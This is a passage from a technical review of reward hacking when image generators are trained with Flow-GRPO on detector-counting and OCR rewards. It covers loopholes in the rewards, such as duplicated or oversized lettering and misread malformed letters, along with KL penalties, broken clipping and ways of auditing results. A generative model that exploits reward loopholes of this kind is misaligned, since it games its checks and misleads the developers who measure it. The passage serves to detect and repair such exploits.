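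Steering can also damage a picture while keeping its count correct. When Zafar and colleagues left out a term that kept the picture close to its subject, a weaker generator, InstaFlow, turned oranges into a robot while the count stayed accurate, though Stable Diffusion didn't fail this way. In some of their other pictures, the view zoomed in until the right number of objects remained, which can be a good answer. Yoo and colleagues got patchy artefacts when they kept none of the original noise, although that setting gave the highest counting score. All these methods use gradients, so their failures show which pictures a counter can score as correct, but not that GRPO would find the same pictures.

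### Recounting the pictures

A developer can start by recounting the objects in the trained generator's passing pictures at several detector thresholds. The count should stay the same over a wide range if the objects are whole and well separated, but it is likely to change if the detector counted a fragment or narrowly missed an extra object. The developer can then run the same test on the starting generator's passing pictures for the same prompts. If 90% of those keep their count when the threshold moves slightly, but only 70% of the trained generator's do, training has probably favoured pictures close to the threshold.

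The next recount should use a regression counter, which doesn't depend on boxes or on how the program merges them and will be most useful on crowded pictures. The developer can repeat Zeng and colleagues' shrinking test to see whether the count changes before relying on the counter for pictures with a few large objects. CountGD is a poor choice for checking a reward based on Grounding DINO because it builds on that detector and may share its errors.

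People should mainly check crowded pictures and those where the automated counters disagree. Yoo and colleagues asked volunteers to type the number of objects they saw, without telling them which method had made the picture. At least two people counted each picture, and their agreement was high (0.924, where 1 is perfect). The developer should also hide the requested number from the people counting, and decide in advance whether to include reflections and printed images of the object.

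The most useful result is the detector's count minus the human count, averaged separately for each requested number. If the average among passing pictures for "ten apples" falls from about 0 before training to −0.8 afterwards, the generator has learned to draw extra apples that the detector misses. Overcounts and undercounts can cancel out to give an average near 0, so the developer should also record how many of the passing pictures contain exactly ten apples.

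## Reading text with OCR

Text is easier to check than most things in an image because the prompt gives the exact string that should appear. An OCR reward can still be wrong if the OCR engine misreads the image or if the scoring rule incorrectly compares the engine's output with that string.

### The usual reward

The OCR reward released with Flow-GRPO, which Zhang and Liu set out in detail, uses the engine PaddleOCR. The program converts the target string and the engine's output to lower case and removes the spaces. It then computes the edit distance $d$, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. For a target of $\ell$ characters, the reward is

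$$1 - \frac{\min(d, \ell)}{\ell}$$

The minimum keeps the reward from falling below zero. If the target appears anywhere in the engine's output, $d$ counts as 0 and the picture gets the full reward.

Suppose the prompt asks for a bakery sign that reads "Fresh Bread". The target becomes "freshbread", which has 10 characters.

| Engine's output | Edit distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| FRESH BREAD | 0 | 1 |
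| FRESHBREAD | 0 | 1 |
| FRESH BRAED | 2 | 0.8 |
| BREAD FRESH | 6 | 0.4 |
| FRESH BREAD FRESH BREAD | 0, by the exception | 1 |
| FRESH BREAD OPEN DAILY | 0, by the exception | 1 |
| FRESH BRAED OPEN DAILY | 10 | 0 |

Extra text does not lower the reward when the generator spells the target correctly, but it lowers the misspelled sign's reward from 0.8 to 0. Training therefore discourages extra words only while the target is still misspelled. After that, the generator can cover the wall with copies of the phrase, or with gibberish, and keep the full reward. A correct sign can also score only 0.4 if it has one word on each line and the OCR engine returns the lower line first.

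The exception also creates a rule gap by giving SPEEDWAY full marks when the prompt asks for "speed". Other rule gaps come from removing spaces, which makes "now here" equal to "nowhere", and from lower-casing, which makes "US" equal to "us". The formula also has no term for size, position, colour or typeface, and this rule gap lets words that belong on a small brass plaque fill the picture or float in the sky.

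### How engines misread generated lettering

*TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the OCR engine's errors into two kinds. In misinterpretation, the engine reads malformed letters as the word they resemble. If the generator draws "BREAD" with a gap in the B and an extra bar on the E, the engine may still return "BREAD", and the picture scores 1. In invisibility, the engine skips blurred or badly distorted text.

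OCR engines misinterpret text because developers train them to recover it from poor or partly covered print, where filling in a missing stroke is usually correct. Invisibility can lower the reward or keep it too high. If the engine skips the target text, the score drops, which is fair when people can't read it either. If it skips surplus gibberish, the score doesn't drop, even under a rule that penalises extra words.

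Zhu and colleagues tested recognisers on 1,061 samples, most of them from generated pictures in which annotators had marked every malformed character. A recogniser's answer counted as correct only if it reported between 70% and 143% of the true number of malformed characters. The table gives recall on whole pictures for malformed characters and for well-formed text.

| Recogniser | Malformed, English | Malformed, Chinese | Well-formed, English | Well-formed, Chinese |
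|---|---|---|---|---|
| PP-OCRv5 | 0% | 1.3% | 72.0% | 92.1% |
| GOT-OCR-2.0 | 0% | 0.4% | 61.0% | 85.3% |
| MonkeyOCR | 0% | 1.3% | 57.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5 | 15.0% | 22.0% | 55.6% | 75.8% |
| TextPecker (built on Qwen3-VL-8B) | 96.9% | 98.1% | 91.8% | 97.2% |

The zeros are weaker evidence against ordinary OCR engines than they seem, because these engines have no symbol for a malformed letter and could hardly have scored anything else. The test also doesn't measure how often a malformed word earns the full reward. Many malformed letters make the engine return a wrong letter, which lowers the reward. GPT-5's result is more informative, because it was instructed to mark malformed letters and still found only 15% of them in English.

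PP-OCRv5 recovered only 72% of the well-formed English text, so a reward built on it would wrongly mark down some correct signs.

### What training does to the lettering

Zhang and Liu tested the OCR-trained version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 200 held-out prompts, each asking for a string of 5 to 27 characters. The share of pictures that earned the full reward, which they call a verbatim reading, rose from 19% before training to 64% after. It rose from 28% to 73% for strings of at most 13 characters, and from 10% to 51% for strings of 17 or more.

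The mean reward rose from 0.54 to 0.92. The pictures that still fell short must therefore average about 0.78, or roughly two wrong characters in a ten-character string. Liu and colleagues reported 92% text accuracy for Flow-GRPO, which matches this mean, so it shouldn't be read as 92% of signs being correct.

The generator learned to write new strings. Before training, it never produced 42 of the 200 strings in 32 attempts each. After training, it produced 37 of those at least once, and it got "Unlock Secrets" right in 28 of 32 images. It never produced the other five, which include "subsequently" and "E=mc²". The formula's failure may be an OCR error, since an engine that reads the superscript 2 as an ordinary 2 would reject even a correct image. PaddleOCR both computed the reward and scored these results, so the gains include any images with malformed letters that it read as correct.

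After Flow-GRPO training with an OCR reward, FLUX.1-dev's lettering became so huge, bold and upright that it crowded out the scene. In one example, a map became a giant banner. Wang and colleagues asked 21 people to compare pictures that four versions of the generator made from 20 prompts and choose the best for text accuracy, agreement with the prompt and general quality.

| Version of FLUX.1-dev | OCR score | Best text | Best agreement with prompt | Best quality |
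|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.87 | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, trained for longer | 0.95 | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| Tie between trained versions | | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the three trained versions wrote almost equally accurate text. If so, most of the rise from 0.87 to 0.95 came from making correct text easier for the OCR engine to read. Twenty prompts are too few to rule out a small real gain in accuracy, but people clearly found the images worse after the longest training, preferring that version least often for both quality and agreement with the prompt.

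The growth in lettering probably requires both an error in the OCR engine and a gap in the reward rule. The engine reads small or slanted text less reliably, so larger, straighter text tends to earn a higher reward. The rule has no term for text size to limit the growth.

Ratings from UnifiedReward, an automatic judge, followed a similar pattern. The rating for agreement with the prompt rose from 3.26 to 3.29 as the spelling improved, then fell to 3.12 in the longest-trained version. Unlike GenEval's prompts, these prompts describe a whole scene, so missing details could lower the rating.

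*Multi-GRPO* (2025) describes the same drift in another generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, trained with Flow-GRPO on a mixture of rewards for spelling, text colour and human preference. The text became more legible, but it tended to sit in flat, centred blocks that looked pasted onto the picture. The evidence is a set of example pictures, but it suggests that adding a preference model doesn't necessarily keep lettering looking like part of the scene.

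### How harmful are the malformed letters?

The tables in *TextPecker* show that training with a plain OCR reward reduced malformed letters, even though training might be expected to preserve or even multiply them if the OCR engine reads them as correct. Zhu and colleagues trained three generators with either a plain OCR reward or their own reward, which penalises malformed characters. They scored letter quality as one minus the share of characters that TextPecker flags as malformed. For FLUX.1-dev, this score rose from 0.672 to 0.976 with the plain OCR reward and to 0.988 with the new one. The table gives the share of characters flagged, calculated from the scores on their main set of prompts.

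| Generator and script | Before training | Plain OCR reward | TextPecker reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, English | 32.9% | 6.0% | 4.1% |
| FLUX.1-dev, English | 32.8% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Qwen-Image, English | 3.6% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Qwen-Image, Chinese | 6.7% | 4.7% | 2.7% |

Training with the plain reward removed about 93% of FLUX.1-dev's flagged characters, even though the reward's OCR engine had detected none of the malformed English letters in the earlier test. This is probably because a badly malformed letter often changes the engine's output. Clearer letters therefore score higher on average, and GRPO needs only that difference. The reward misses only faults too slight to change the engine's reading. Larger lettering may also help, because it gives the generator more pixels for each stroke.

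Zhu and colleagues report 15 comparisons across several sets of prompts. In all of them, the plain reward improved letter quality and the new reward improved it further. The blind spot therefore appears to leave some faults uncorrected, but there is no sign that training exploits it.

TextPecker supplied both the new reward and the measurements, which favours the new reward. The plain OCR reward's success is more convincing as a result, but the new reward's extra gain is less so. The size of that gain is also uncertain for Stable Diffusion, because two tables report different letter quality after plain OCR training (0.940 and 0.907). The other two versions have the same scores in both tables, so the new reward's advantage is either 2 or 5 points.

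An outside test of TextPecker gives another reason for caution. In *TextVerifier*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 7,358 Chinese characters from generated pictures, and human annotators confirmed that 642 of the characters were wrong. TextPecker found 76.5% of the wrong characters, but only 48% of the characters it flagged were actually wrong. These figures imply that it also flagged about 530 of the 6,716 correct characters, or 8%.

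TextPecker's false-alarm rate must be lower on pictures from the trained versions of Qwen-Image, because it flagged less than 5% of all Chinese characters there. Many of those flags could still be false alarms, so some of the improvement from 4.7% to 2.7% may come from Qwen-Image avoiding shapes that TextPecker wrongly flags. The two groups also define a fault differently, since TextPecker counts blur and misalignment as well as wrong strokes.

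The blind spot probably matters more for Chinese than for English. In English, a wrong letter shape often turns one letter into another, which raises the edit distance. Chinese has thousands of characters built from many strokes, so a character with an extra or missing stroke usually still looks more like the intended character than any other. The TextVerifier paper shows a clearly wrong character that PP-OCRv6, a newer version of the engine, read as the intended one with confidence above 0.99.

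Within Qwen-Image, the plain OCR reward removed 69% of flagged characters in English but only 30% in Chinese. The difference was smaller on the two other benchmarks with prompts in both languages, where the reward removed 53% to 62% in English and 42% to 48% in Chinese. Zhu and colleagues tested only these two scripts. Results for Japanese kanji would probably be similar to those for Chinese because the characters have the same dense structure.

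Small error rates add up over a sentence. If 2.4% of letters are malformed and the faults are independent, a 12-letter English sign has a 25% chance of containing at least one. At 1.2%, the chance is 13%. For a 20-character Chinese sentence, error rates of 4.7% and 2.7% give chances of 62% and 42%. Real faults tend to cluster in the same pictures, so fewer pictures would be affected. But even one fault may make a textbook or printed poster unusable.

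Before training, a developer can test how well a particular OCR engine detects malformed characters in a particular script. Zhu and colleagues made synthetic faults by deleting strokes from standard characters, swapping their positions or inserting strokes from other characters. The developer can place such characters on otherwise correct signs and record how often the reward stays at 1. Scoring correct text at progressively smaller sizes and steeper angles will show where false rejections begin.

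### Repairing the reward

The most direct repair for malformed letters is a recogniser that can report them. Zhu and colleagues trained vision-language models on 1.4 million samples, in which a special marker replaced each malformed character. If the recogniser reads $N_P$ characters and marks $N_a$ of them as malformed, the quality part of the reward is

$$1 - 5\,\frac{N_a}{N_P}$$

with a minimum of 0. One malformed letter in "Fresh Bread" therefore halves the quality score, and two reduce it to 0. The larger recogniser added little time, since 100 training steps took 5.52 hours instead of 5.40.

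The other half of the reward matches individual words instead of comparing one long string. The program pairs words in the target with words in the picture to minimize the total edit distance. It divides each pair's distance by the length of the longer word, sums the results, and adds 1 for every unmatched word. It then divides this total by the number of words in the target or the picture, whichever has more. The score is 1 minus the result.

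FRESH BREAD OPEN DAILY now scores 0.5 because two of its four words are extra, and a sign with FRESH BREAD written twice scores the same. BREAD FRESH scores 1, so a correct sign isn't penalized if the OCR engine returns its lines in the wrong order. FRESHBREAD falls to 0.25, so a correct sign can now score very low if the engine misses a space.

Zhu and colleagues added these changes one at a time for FLUX.1-dev. Word matching with the old engine raised TextPecker's score for wording from 0.602 to 0.644 but left its score for letter quality at 0.976. Replacing the engine with TextPecker raised the two scores to 0.702 and 0.984, and adding the quality term raised them to 0.719 and 0.988. About half of the improvement in the wording score came from switching to TextPecker, though TextPecker was also used to measure that improvement.

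TextPecker is less accurate on decorative lettering, where a designer may join strokes or replace part of a letter with a drawing. On pictures from another generator, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for malformed characters fell from 0.752 on normal lettering to 0.571 on extreme styles. If TextPecker rejects decorative letters that people would accept, training will favour plain typefaces.

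A judge that is given the intended character can avoid some false alarms. TextVerifier compares a crop of each character with normal examples of the intended one. It was trained partly on pairs of the same character drawn by an early and a late version of a text-drawing model, with the later one usually better formed. On its developers' test, it reached an F1 of 0.844, compared with 0.590 for TextPecker. Used as a reward, it reduced errors further. *Decompose Radicals, Then Reward* (2026) also breaks Chinese characters into components, so that the reward can distinguish an almost correct character from one with several wrong parts.

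General vision-language models are a less promising substitute. *TextAlign* (2026) uses one to judge the whole image, the words and the characters separately. This covers faults that edit distance misses, such as an image with no readable text. However, GPT-5's low recall is a reason to test such a model on malformed letters before relying on it.

Penalising every extra word also penalises text that belongs in the scene, such as opening hours and prices in a bakery window. *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores unrequested text only on the shape of its letters, so it penalises gibberish but not a well-drawn price. It also scores each requested phrase separately and applies the result mainly to the part of the picture that contains the phrase. If a poster has a perfect title and a malformed subtitle, training can then reinforce the title and discourage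 the subtitle.

Another fix uses the OCR engine's confidence in each word. *VAR RL Done Right* (Sun, Qu and colleagues, 2026) adds two scores and subtracts a penalty for surplus or missing characters. The first score is based on whether each target word appears, multiplied by the engine's confidence in it. If a word appears more than once, the score uses the lowest confidence, which discourages blurred duplicates. The second score measures how closely the best match resembles each target word, also weighted by confidence.

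Suppose the engine reads FRESH at confidence 0.98 and BREAD at 0.95. Both scores are 0.965, for a total of 1.93. If a blurred second BREAD appears at 0.40, the first score falls to 0.69 and the penalty is 0.12. The total drops to about 1.54 if the second score still uses the clearer copy. A sharp duplicate at 0.95 would lower the total by only the 0.12 penalty, so this rule discourages repetition much less than word matching does.

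With this reward, the word accuracy of the generator NextFlow rose from 55% to 78% on a benchmark of English text. Sun and colleagues also changed the training method and didn't test the reward's terms separately, so it's unknown how much the confidence terms contributed.

OCR confidence is also a poor guide to letter shape. In TextVerifier's test, it reached an F1 of only 0.526 for finding wrong characters. *TextRefine* (2026) rewards the probability that a recogniser assigns to the intended character, which gives a smoother score than a simple match but depends on the same recogniser detecting the fault. Rewarding confidence might even strengthen the drift towards large, upright lettering if the OCR engine gives such text higher confidence scores.

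None of these text scores measures whether the lettering is the right size or belongs in the scene. Zhu and colleagues found that training on text alone made the pictures look worse, and in further runs they added a preference model and an aesthetic predictor. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) gives OCR accuracy the same weight as each of three scores for preference or agreement with the prompt. A more direct fix would be to deduct points when the text boxes cover a much larger area than they do in the starting generator's correct pictures for the same prompt. Prompts that ask for large lettering, such as a billboard seen up close, would need an exception.

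## How training finds a detector's errors, and what the KL penalty changes

An error in a detector or OCR engine affects training only if the generator draws a picture that triggers it and that picture scores higher than others for the same prompt. An exploit is a picture that earns its reward through such an error. A developer can use the starting generator's pictures to estimate how likely training is to find a given exploit.

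### Which errors a group can reveal

If an exploit appears in 1% of a generator's pictures, a group of 24 contains at least one example with probability $1 - 0.99^{24}$, or about 21%. According to Zhang and Liu, the released Flow-GRPO run scored 48 groups in each epoch (one round of generating pictures and updating the weights). About ten of those groups would contain the exploit at the 1% rate, and about one would at 0.1%.

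Some exploits work for only one prompt, so their chance of appearing during training depends on how often that prompt comes up. In the Flow-GRPO run, 29% of the training samples came from just 160 counting prompts. After 100 epochs, each had come up about nine times on average, so an exploit with a 1% rate on one of them would have had about an 88% chance of appearing. Another 41% of the samples were spread over 20,588 position prompts, and an exploit with the same rate on one of those would have had only about a 2% chance of appearing.

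An exploit's effect on training depends on how the other 23 pictures score. Suppose every picture scores either 1 or 0. If only the exploit scores 1, its advantage is +4.8. If 12 correct pictures also score 1, its advantage falls to +0.92, and training reinforces each correct picture just as much. If all 23 others are correct, every advantage is 0 and training does not reinforce the exploit. Exploits should therefore spread fastest on prompts that the generator rarely gets right.

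### Sharpening and unlocking

Zhang and Liu distinguish two ways training can raise a score. In sharpening, the generator more often produces pictures it could already draw from some of its starting points. In unlocking, it begins to solve prompts it previously failed even after many attempts. To distinguish the two, they drew 32 pictures per prompt from each generator and calculated how often at least one of several attempts would pass.

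| Prompts | Before training, at least one pass in 32 | After training, at least one pass in 32 | Attempts the starting generator needs to match one trained attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| Two objects | 99% | 99% | 10 |
| Counting | 99% | 100% | 8 |
| Colours | 96% | 97% | 5 |
| Two colours | 90% | 98% | 8 |
| Position | 69% | 100% | more than 128 |

Training mostly made the generator more reliable at the first four skills, and it enabled the generator to follow position prompts that it had almost always failed. The starting generator failed all 32 attempts at each of 31 position prompts, while the trained generator passed 93% of the time on the same prompts. Layout was the main obstacle. In a larger sample for those prompts, the starting generator drew both objects in 28% of its pictures and arranged them as requested in 5% of those. When the trained generator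 drew both objects, it arranged them as requested 98% of the time.

According to Zhang and Liu, a failure can be unlocked only if many prompts fail for the same reason, the generator succeeds on some of them, and those prompts make up enough of the training set.

In their own smaller runs, sharpening came first. After training on 26,000 pictures from position prompts alone, the gain was about the same as from allowing one extra attempt per prompt. By 78,000 pictures, the generator had begun to solve prompts it had never solved before, mainly those whose two objects had both appeared in training.

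Zhang and Liu don't apply this distinction to detector errors, but it probably holds for them too, because a given reward produces the same update whether or not it is deserved. If the starting generator sometimes draws a striped blanket that the detector accepts as a zebra, that would be a sharpened exploit. An unlocked exploit would need an error that raises the reward on many prompts. Huge, upright lettering is a plausible example. If the OCR engine reads it more reliably, a generator could learn to draw short words that way, then do the same with long phrases that it had never drawn that way before.

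If this inference is right, a developer can preview many exploits without training. Except on position prompts, a developer can get 90% of the gain from training by generating eight pictures with the starting generator and keeping the one with the highest detector score. These top-scoring pictures are therefore a good sample of what training will make common. If people find that some of them are wrong, those errors are the first to fix.

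This preview can miss exploits that are rare or that training unlocks later. If an exploit doesn't appear in 32 pictures for a prompt, its rate could still be as high as 9%, at 95% confidence. With 128 pictures, the upper limit is 2.3%, and an exploit with a 1% rate would still be absent 28% of the time. Pooling pictures from many prompts helps when the same error could occur on all of them. To catch exploits unlocked late in the run, the developer should also inspect pictures from several points in it, even if the early ones look clean.

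### Small leads and large advantages

The published GRPO formula divides each picture's lead over the group's mean by the group's own standard deviation. He and colleagues point out that this can turn tiny, meaningless differences into strong training signals. Suppose 23 of the 24 pictures receive the same reward and one is ahead by $\delta$. Its advantage is

$$A = \frac{\tfrac{23}{24}\,\delta}{\tfrac{\sqrt{23}}{24}\,\delta} = \sqrt{23} \approx 4.8$$

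The size of a picture's lead in reward cancels out, so a picture that is ahead by 0.25 because it has the right arrangement gets the same advantage as one that is ahead by 0.01 because the detector's confidence changed slightly.

The danger depends on how finely the reward is graded. For a GenEval position prompt, the reward moves in steps of at least 0.25, which rules out a lead of 0.01. Leads that small can easily occur if the developer rewards raw confidence or adds a preference model's score. An OCR reward falls between these cases, since one wrong character in a string of 25 lowers the reward by 0.04.

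The released Flow-GRPO configuration for GenEval differs from the published formula. Zhang and Liu list it as subtracting each prompt's own mean but dividing by a global standard deviation, computed over the whole batch. If that standard deviation is 0.35, a reward 0.25 above the prompt's mean gives an advantage of 0.71, and a reward 0.01 above it gives 0.03. The advantages calculated earlier for the dog and the tie follow the published formula, so under the released configuration they would have the same signs but different sizes.

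Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, recommend global normalisation for language models as well, because they find that normalising within each prompt gives inaccurate advantages and tends to overfit. He and colleagues instead removed the division when training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without a KL penalty. They measured quality with HPSv3, a human-preference model that was not used in training. Ordinary training on the GenEval reward lowered the HPSv3 score by 2.97 points, and removing the division recovered only 0.18 points. With an OCR reward, the score fell by 1.59 points, and removing the division recovered 0.21. Amplified noise therefore seems to explain only a small part of the damage in these runs.

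### What the KL penalty does in theory

The ideal generator under a KL penalty, introduced earlier, multiplies each picture's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results. He and colleagues use this to compare any two pictures, here called $a$ and $b$:

$$\frac{P_{\text{ideal}}(a)}{P_{\text{ideal}}(b)} = e^{(r_a - r_b)/\beta} \times \frac{P_{\text{start}}(a)}{P_{\text{start}}(b)}$$

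If an exploit and a correct picture earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and $\beta$ drops out. Suppose 16% of the starting generator's pictures for "a photo of a zebra" are correct, 1% are striped blankets that the detector accepts, and the rest fail. In the ideal generator, 1 in 17 passing pictures (6%) is a blanket, however strong the penalty is. A stronger penalty only leaves more failing pictures in the output.

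The KL penalty matters when the exploit scores higher than the correct picture. Suppose a prompt asks for a ten-letter phrase on a small shop sign. The starting generator draws a natural sign in 16% of its pictures, but the OCR engine misreads one letter, so these pictures score 0.9. Another 1% show a giant banner and score 1, and the remaining 83% show a badly misspelled sign and score 0.5.

| Penalty strength | Giant banner | Natural sign | Misspelled sign |
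|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 16% | 83% |
| $\beta$ = 0.2 | 6% | 55% | 39% |
| $\beta$ = 0.04 | 43% | 57% | under 0.1% |
| $\beta$ = 0.01 | 99.9% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A strong KL penalty keeps the banner rare but also leaves many signs misspelled. At a penalty of 0.01, a difference of one misread letter is enough for the banner to replace the natural sign almost completely.

Real runs differ from this ideal partly because training uses only the pictures the generator draws, while the ideal generator accounts for every possible picture. If a texture with a starting probability of one in a million were the only way to earn a reward of 1 instead of 0, the ideal generator at a $\beta$ of 0.04 would draw almost nothing else. But a run of 1,000 epochs at Flow-GRPO's batch size draws about 1.15 million pictures, so the texture would probably appear only once or twice.

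Normalisation also changes the strength of the penalty. Dividing the rewards by a standard deviation of 0.25 makes the differences between them four times larger, so a $\beta$ of 0.04 acts roughly like 0.01 on undivided rewards. When each group uses its own standard deviation, the effective penalty varies from prompt to prompt and is weakest where the standard deviation is smallest, for example where one exploit passes and the other 23 images fail.

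The penalty may not apply to every picture either. Zhang and Liu note that the Flow-GRPO program discards pictures with an advantage of zero before each update. When every picture in a group passes, all of them have an advantage of zero, so the group contributes neither a reward signal nor a penalty. Such groups become more common as the score rises. When Ma and colleagues dropped the penalty for groups with equal rewards in Janus-Pro, a different type of generator, training became less stable and the images got worse.

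Clipping, another safeguard, can also fail. Before each update, the program compares how probable each denoising step is under the current weights with how probable it was when the generator drew the picture. Clipping should stop reinforcing a step in a high-scoring picture once this ratio passes an upper limit slightly above 1. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) reports that in Flow-GRPO the ratios are biased and the upper limit has no effect. Measurements in its supplement show no steps clipped at the upper limit, and clipping at the lower limit was common only in the last step. Training can therefore keep making a high-scoring exploit more probable without clipping limiting it.

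### Runs with and without the penalty

Zhang and Liu's results for "a purple bear" show how the penalty can preserve the starting generator's habits. The generator trained with the penalty kept drawing the toys that the detector classes as teddy bears, and none of its 32 pictures passed. The generator trained without it drew an animal, and all 32 pictures passed. But it also gave every picture the same pale background, whatever the prompt, and drew nearly identical compositions from different starting points.

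They attribute the difference to the cause of the failure. The generator's tendency to draw a toy for "purple bear" is specific to those words, so progress on other prompts doesn't correct it, and the KL penalty discourages changing it. Whether the change would be an improvement depends on what the user wants, but the penalty discourages it equally whether or not the detector is right to reject the toy.

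The two trained versions had similar overall scores but differed on many individual prompts. The strict GenEval score was 0.91 with the penalty and 0.92 without it. Success rates differed by more than 10 percentage points on 117 of the 553 prompts. The version without the penalty did better on 62 of these, and the version with it did better on 55. The table shows some of the largest differences, given as the number of pictures out of 32 that passed.

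| Prompt | Before training | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| a purple bear | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| a brown orange | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| an orange handbag and a green carrot | 0 | 2 | 25 |
| a tie right of a baseball bat | 0 | 30 | 3 |
| a cow and a horse | 9 | 30 | 3 |
| a white sandwich | 9 | 27 | 1 |
| a red umbrella and a blue couch | 24 | 31 | 9 |

Ten prompts ended more than 10 points below the starting generator in the run without the penalty, compared with one in the run with it. Each setup was run only once, so some of these differences could come from chance.

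To measure the effect on quality, He and colleagues trained the same generator on the GenEval reward for 2,000 steps. They then used judges whose scores weren't part of the reward to score its pictures for the 200 prompts of DrawBench, a general test set.

| Version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | HPSv3 | Aesthetics | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 9.70 | 5.07 | 0.83 |
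| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 4.80 | 0.73 |
| No penalty, no division by the standard deviation | 0.94 | 6.91 | 4.91 | 0.79 |
| $\beta$ = 0.01, no division by the standard deviation | 0.81 | 10.17 | 5.15 | 0.97 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 5.09 | 0.95 |

The third and fourth rows are the fair comparison because they differ only in the penalty. With the penalty, every quality score ended above its starting level, but the GenEval score was 13 points lower. GARDO, which applies the penalty mainly where scores from the aesthetic model and ImageReward disagree with the reward, kept most of the quality without losing any of the GenEval score. HPSv3 is therefore the only one of the three quality scores that had no influence on GARDO's training.

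Both versions trained for the same number of steps, so the penalised one might have been at an earlier stage of the same decline. Runs by He et al. with another training method, DiffusionNFT, make that less likely. Without a penalty, that method reached a GenEval score of 0.94 and an HPSv3 score of only 5.66. With a $\beta$ of 0.04 and three times as many steps, it reached 0.90 and 10.04. The penalised version had almost matched the unpenalised one on GenEval while its HPSv3 score was still above the starting generator's. However, its aesthetic score fell from 5.07 to 4.55.

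In *dFlowGRPO*, Wan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained FUDOKI, which generates images from discrete tokens, with a KL penalty ($\beta = 0.01$) and without one. Both versions reached 0.93 on GenEval after 3,300 steps, but the one with the penalty scored clearly higher on most of the other measures. The penalty didn't slow training here, though it did in He and colleagues' runs.

Even a very weak penalty can help when a run combines several rewards. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) reports that in such a run, a $\beta$ of 0.001 reduced early reward hacking of the preference scores. The run also ended with a higher score on the GenEval2 benchmark than one without a penalty. One possible reason is that preference scores are easy to raise early on, and slowing that rise leaves more of the training signal for the harder task.

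*GRPO-Guard* found that a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.04$ substantially slowed Flow-GRPO's training on the OCR reward. The paper's own method corrects the importance ratios so that clipping works again. With the same penalty, it learned faster than Flow-GRPO and had higher quality scores. Faulty clipping may therefore cause part of the damage that developers try to prevent with a KL penalty.

These quality scores all come from automatic judges of preference and appearance. They support the claim that a KL penalty limits quality loss, but they don't show whether it reduces false acceptances. In theory, it can't reduce them when a wrong picture gets the same reward as a correct one.

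### Large gains with no visible hacking

Much of the improvement from training is probably real. In Zhang and Liu's tests on prompts that specify where objects go, the share of pictures the detector accepted as correct rose from 16% to 94%. The share with both objects detected exactly once rose from 40% to 96%, and among those, the share with the right arrangement rose from 39% to 98%. False acceptances could explain most of this improvement only if the detector were wrong about a large majority of the newly accepted pictures, and the example pictures show the requested objects clearly separated and in the right places. Nobody checked the full set by eye, so the true share could still be several points below 94%.

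Several papers also report high scores without obvious damage. Wan and colleagues raised FUDOKI's GenEval score from 61% to 93% with no KL penalty and "without evident reward hacking". Five of six automatic scores on DrawBench rose, and the aesthetic score fell slightly. But they ran FUDOKI without classifier-free guidance, a standard sampling technique that strengthens the prompt's influence. The original model scores 77% on GenEval with guidance, so some of the improvement may have restored quality lost by running without it.

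*Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions for Flow Matching Model Alignment* (2025) reports a GenEval score of 0.97 without a KL penalty. Its average over five quality and preference scores was 9% higher than Flow-GRPO's. But Flow-GRPO can lose a lot of quality without a penalty, so this improvement doesn't by itself show that the trained model kept the starting generator's quality.

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found no indication of reward hacking in their images, as they report in *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects*. Their method, TP-GRPO, gives each denoising step its own reward and puts extra weight on steps that reverse the reward's trend. The table compares their own run of Flow-GRPO with two versions of TP-GRPO, one that defines these reversing steps loosely and one that defines them more strictly. DeQA is an automatic measure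 of image quality.

| Reward and training method | Score on the reward | DeQA | Aesthetics | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 3.83 | 5.38 | 0.60 |
| GenEval, Flow-GRPO | 0.97 | 3.86 | 5.22 | 0.88 |
| GenEval, TP-GRPO (loose) | 0.97 | 3.96 | 5.35 | 0.93 |
| GenEval, TP-GRPO (strict) | 0.97 | 3.98 | 5.25 | 0.87 |
| OCR, Flow-GRPO | 0.96 | 3.46 | 5.09 | 0.69 |
| OCR, TP-GRPO (loose) | 0.97 | 3.25 | 5.09 | 0.64 |
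| OCR, TP-GRPO (strict) | 0.97 | 3.48 | 5.11 | 0.74 |

The results with the GenEval reward support them, apart from a small drop in aesthetics. With the OCR reward, image quality fell clearly under both methods while the ImageReward score rose, so a developer tracking only ImageReward would have missed the decline.

*GRPO-Guard* reports severe reward hacking when generators are trained with Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO without a KL penalty. Pictures from DanceGRPO developed horizontal and vertical stripes. With the OCR reward, lettering took up more and more of each picture until the rest of the scene collapsed. The paper's supplement shows that in the earliest denoising steps, the over-trained generator laid out little more than the main objects, such as a dog and a table, and in the last steps it failed to remove all the noise. People who compared 100 pairs of pictures for each of the two rewards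 clearly preferred those from GRPO-Guard's corrected training.

These findings are compatible because the runs used different penalties, samplers and rewards. They also share a limitation, which is that neither DrawBench scores nor example pictures are likely to reveal that the detector has accepted a striped sock as a tie. DrawBench scores can show that a generator has become worse at ordinary prompts, and example pictures can show stripes or giant lettering. But if 5% of the passing pictures in a run with a GenEval score of 0.93 are false acceptances, the true score is about 0.88, while the reported score is still 0.93 and the DrawBench scores might not change. To find these errors, the developer has to recheck the passing pictures with another judge or with people.

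### Settings to choose

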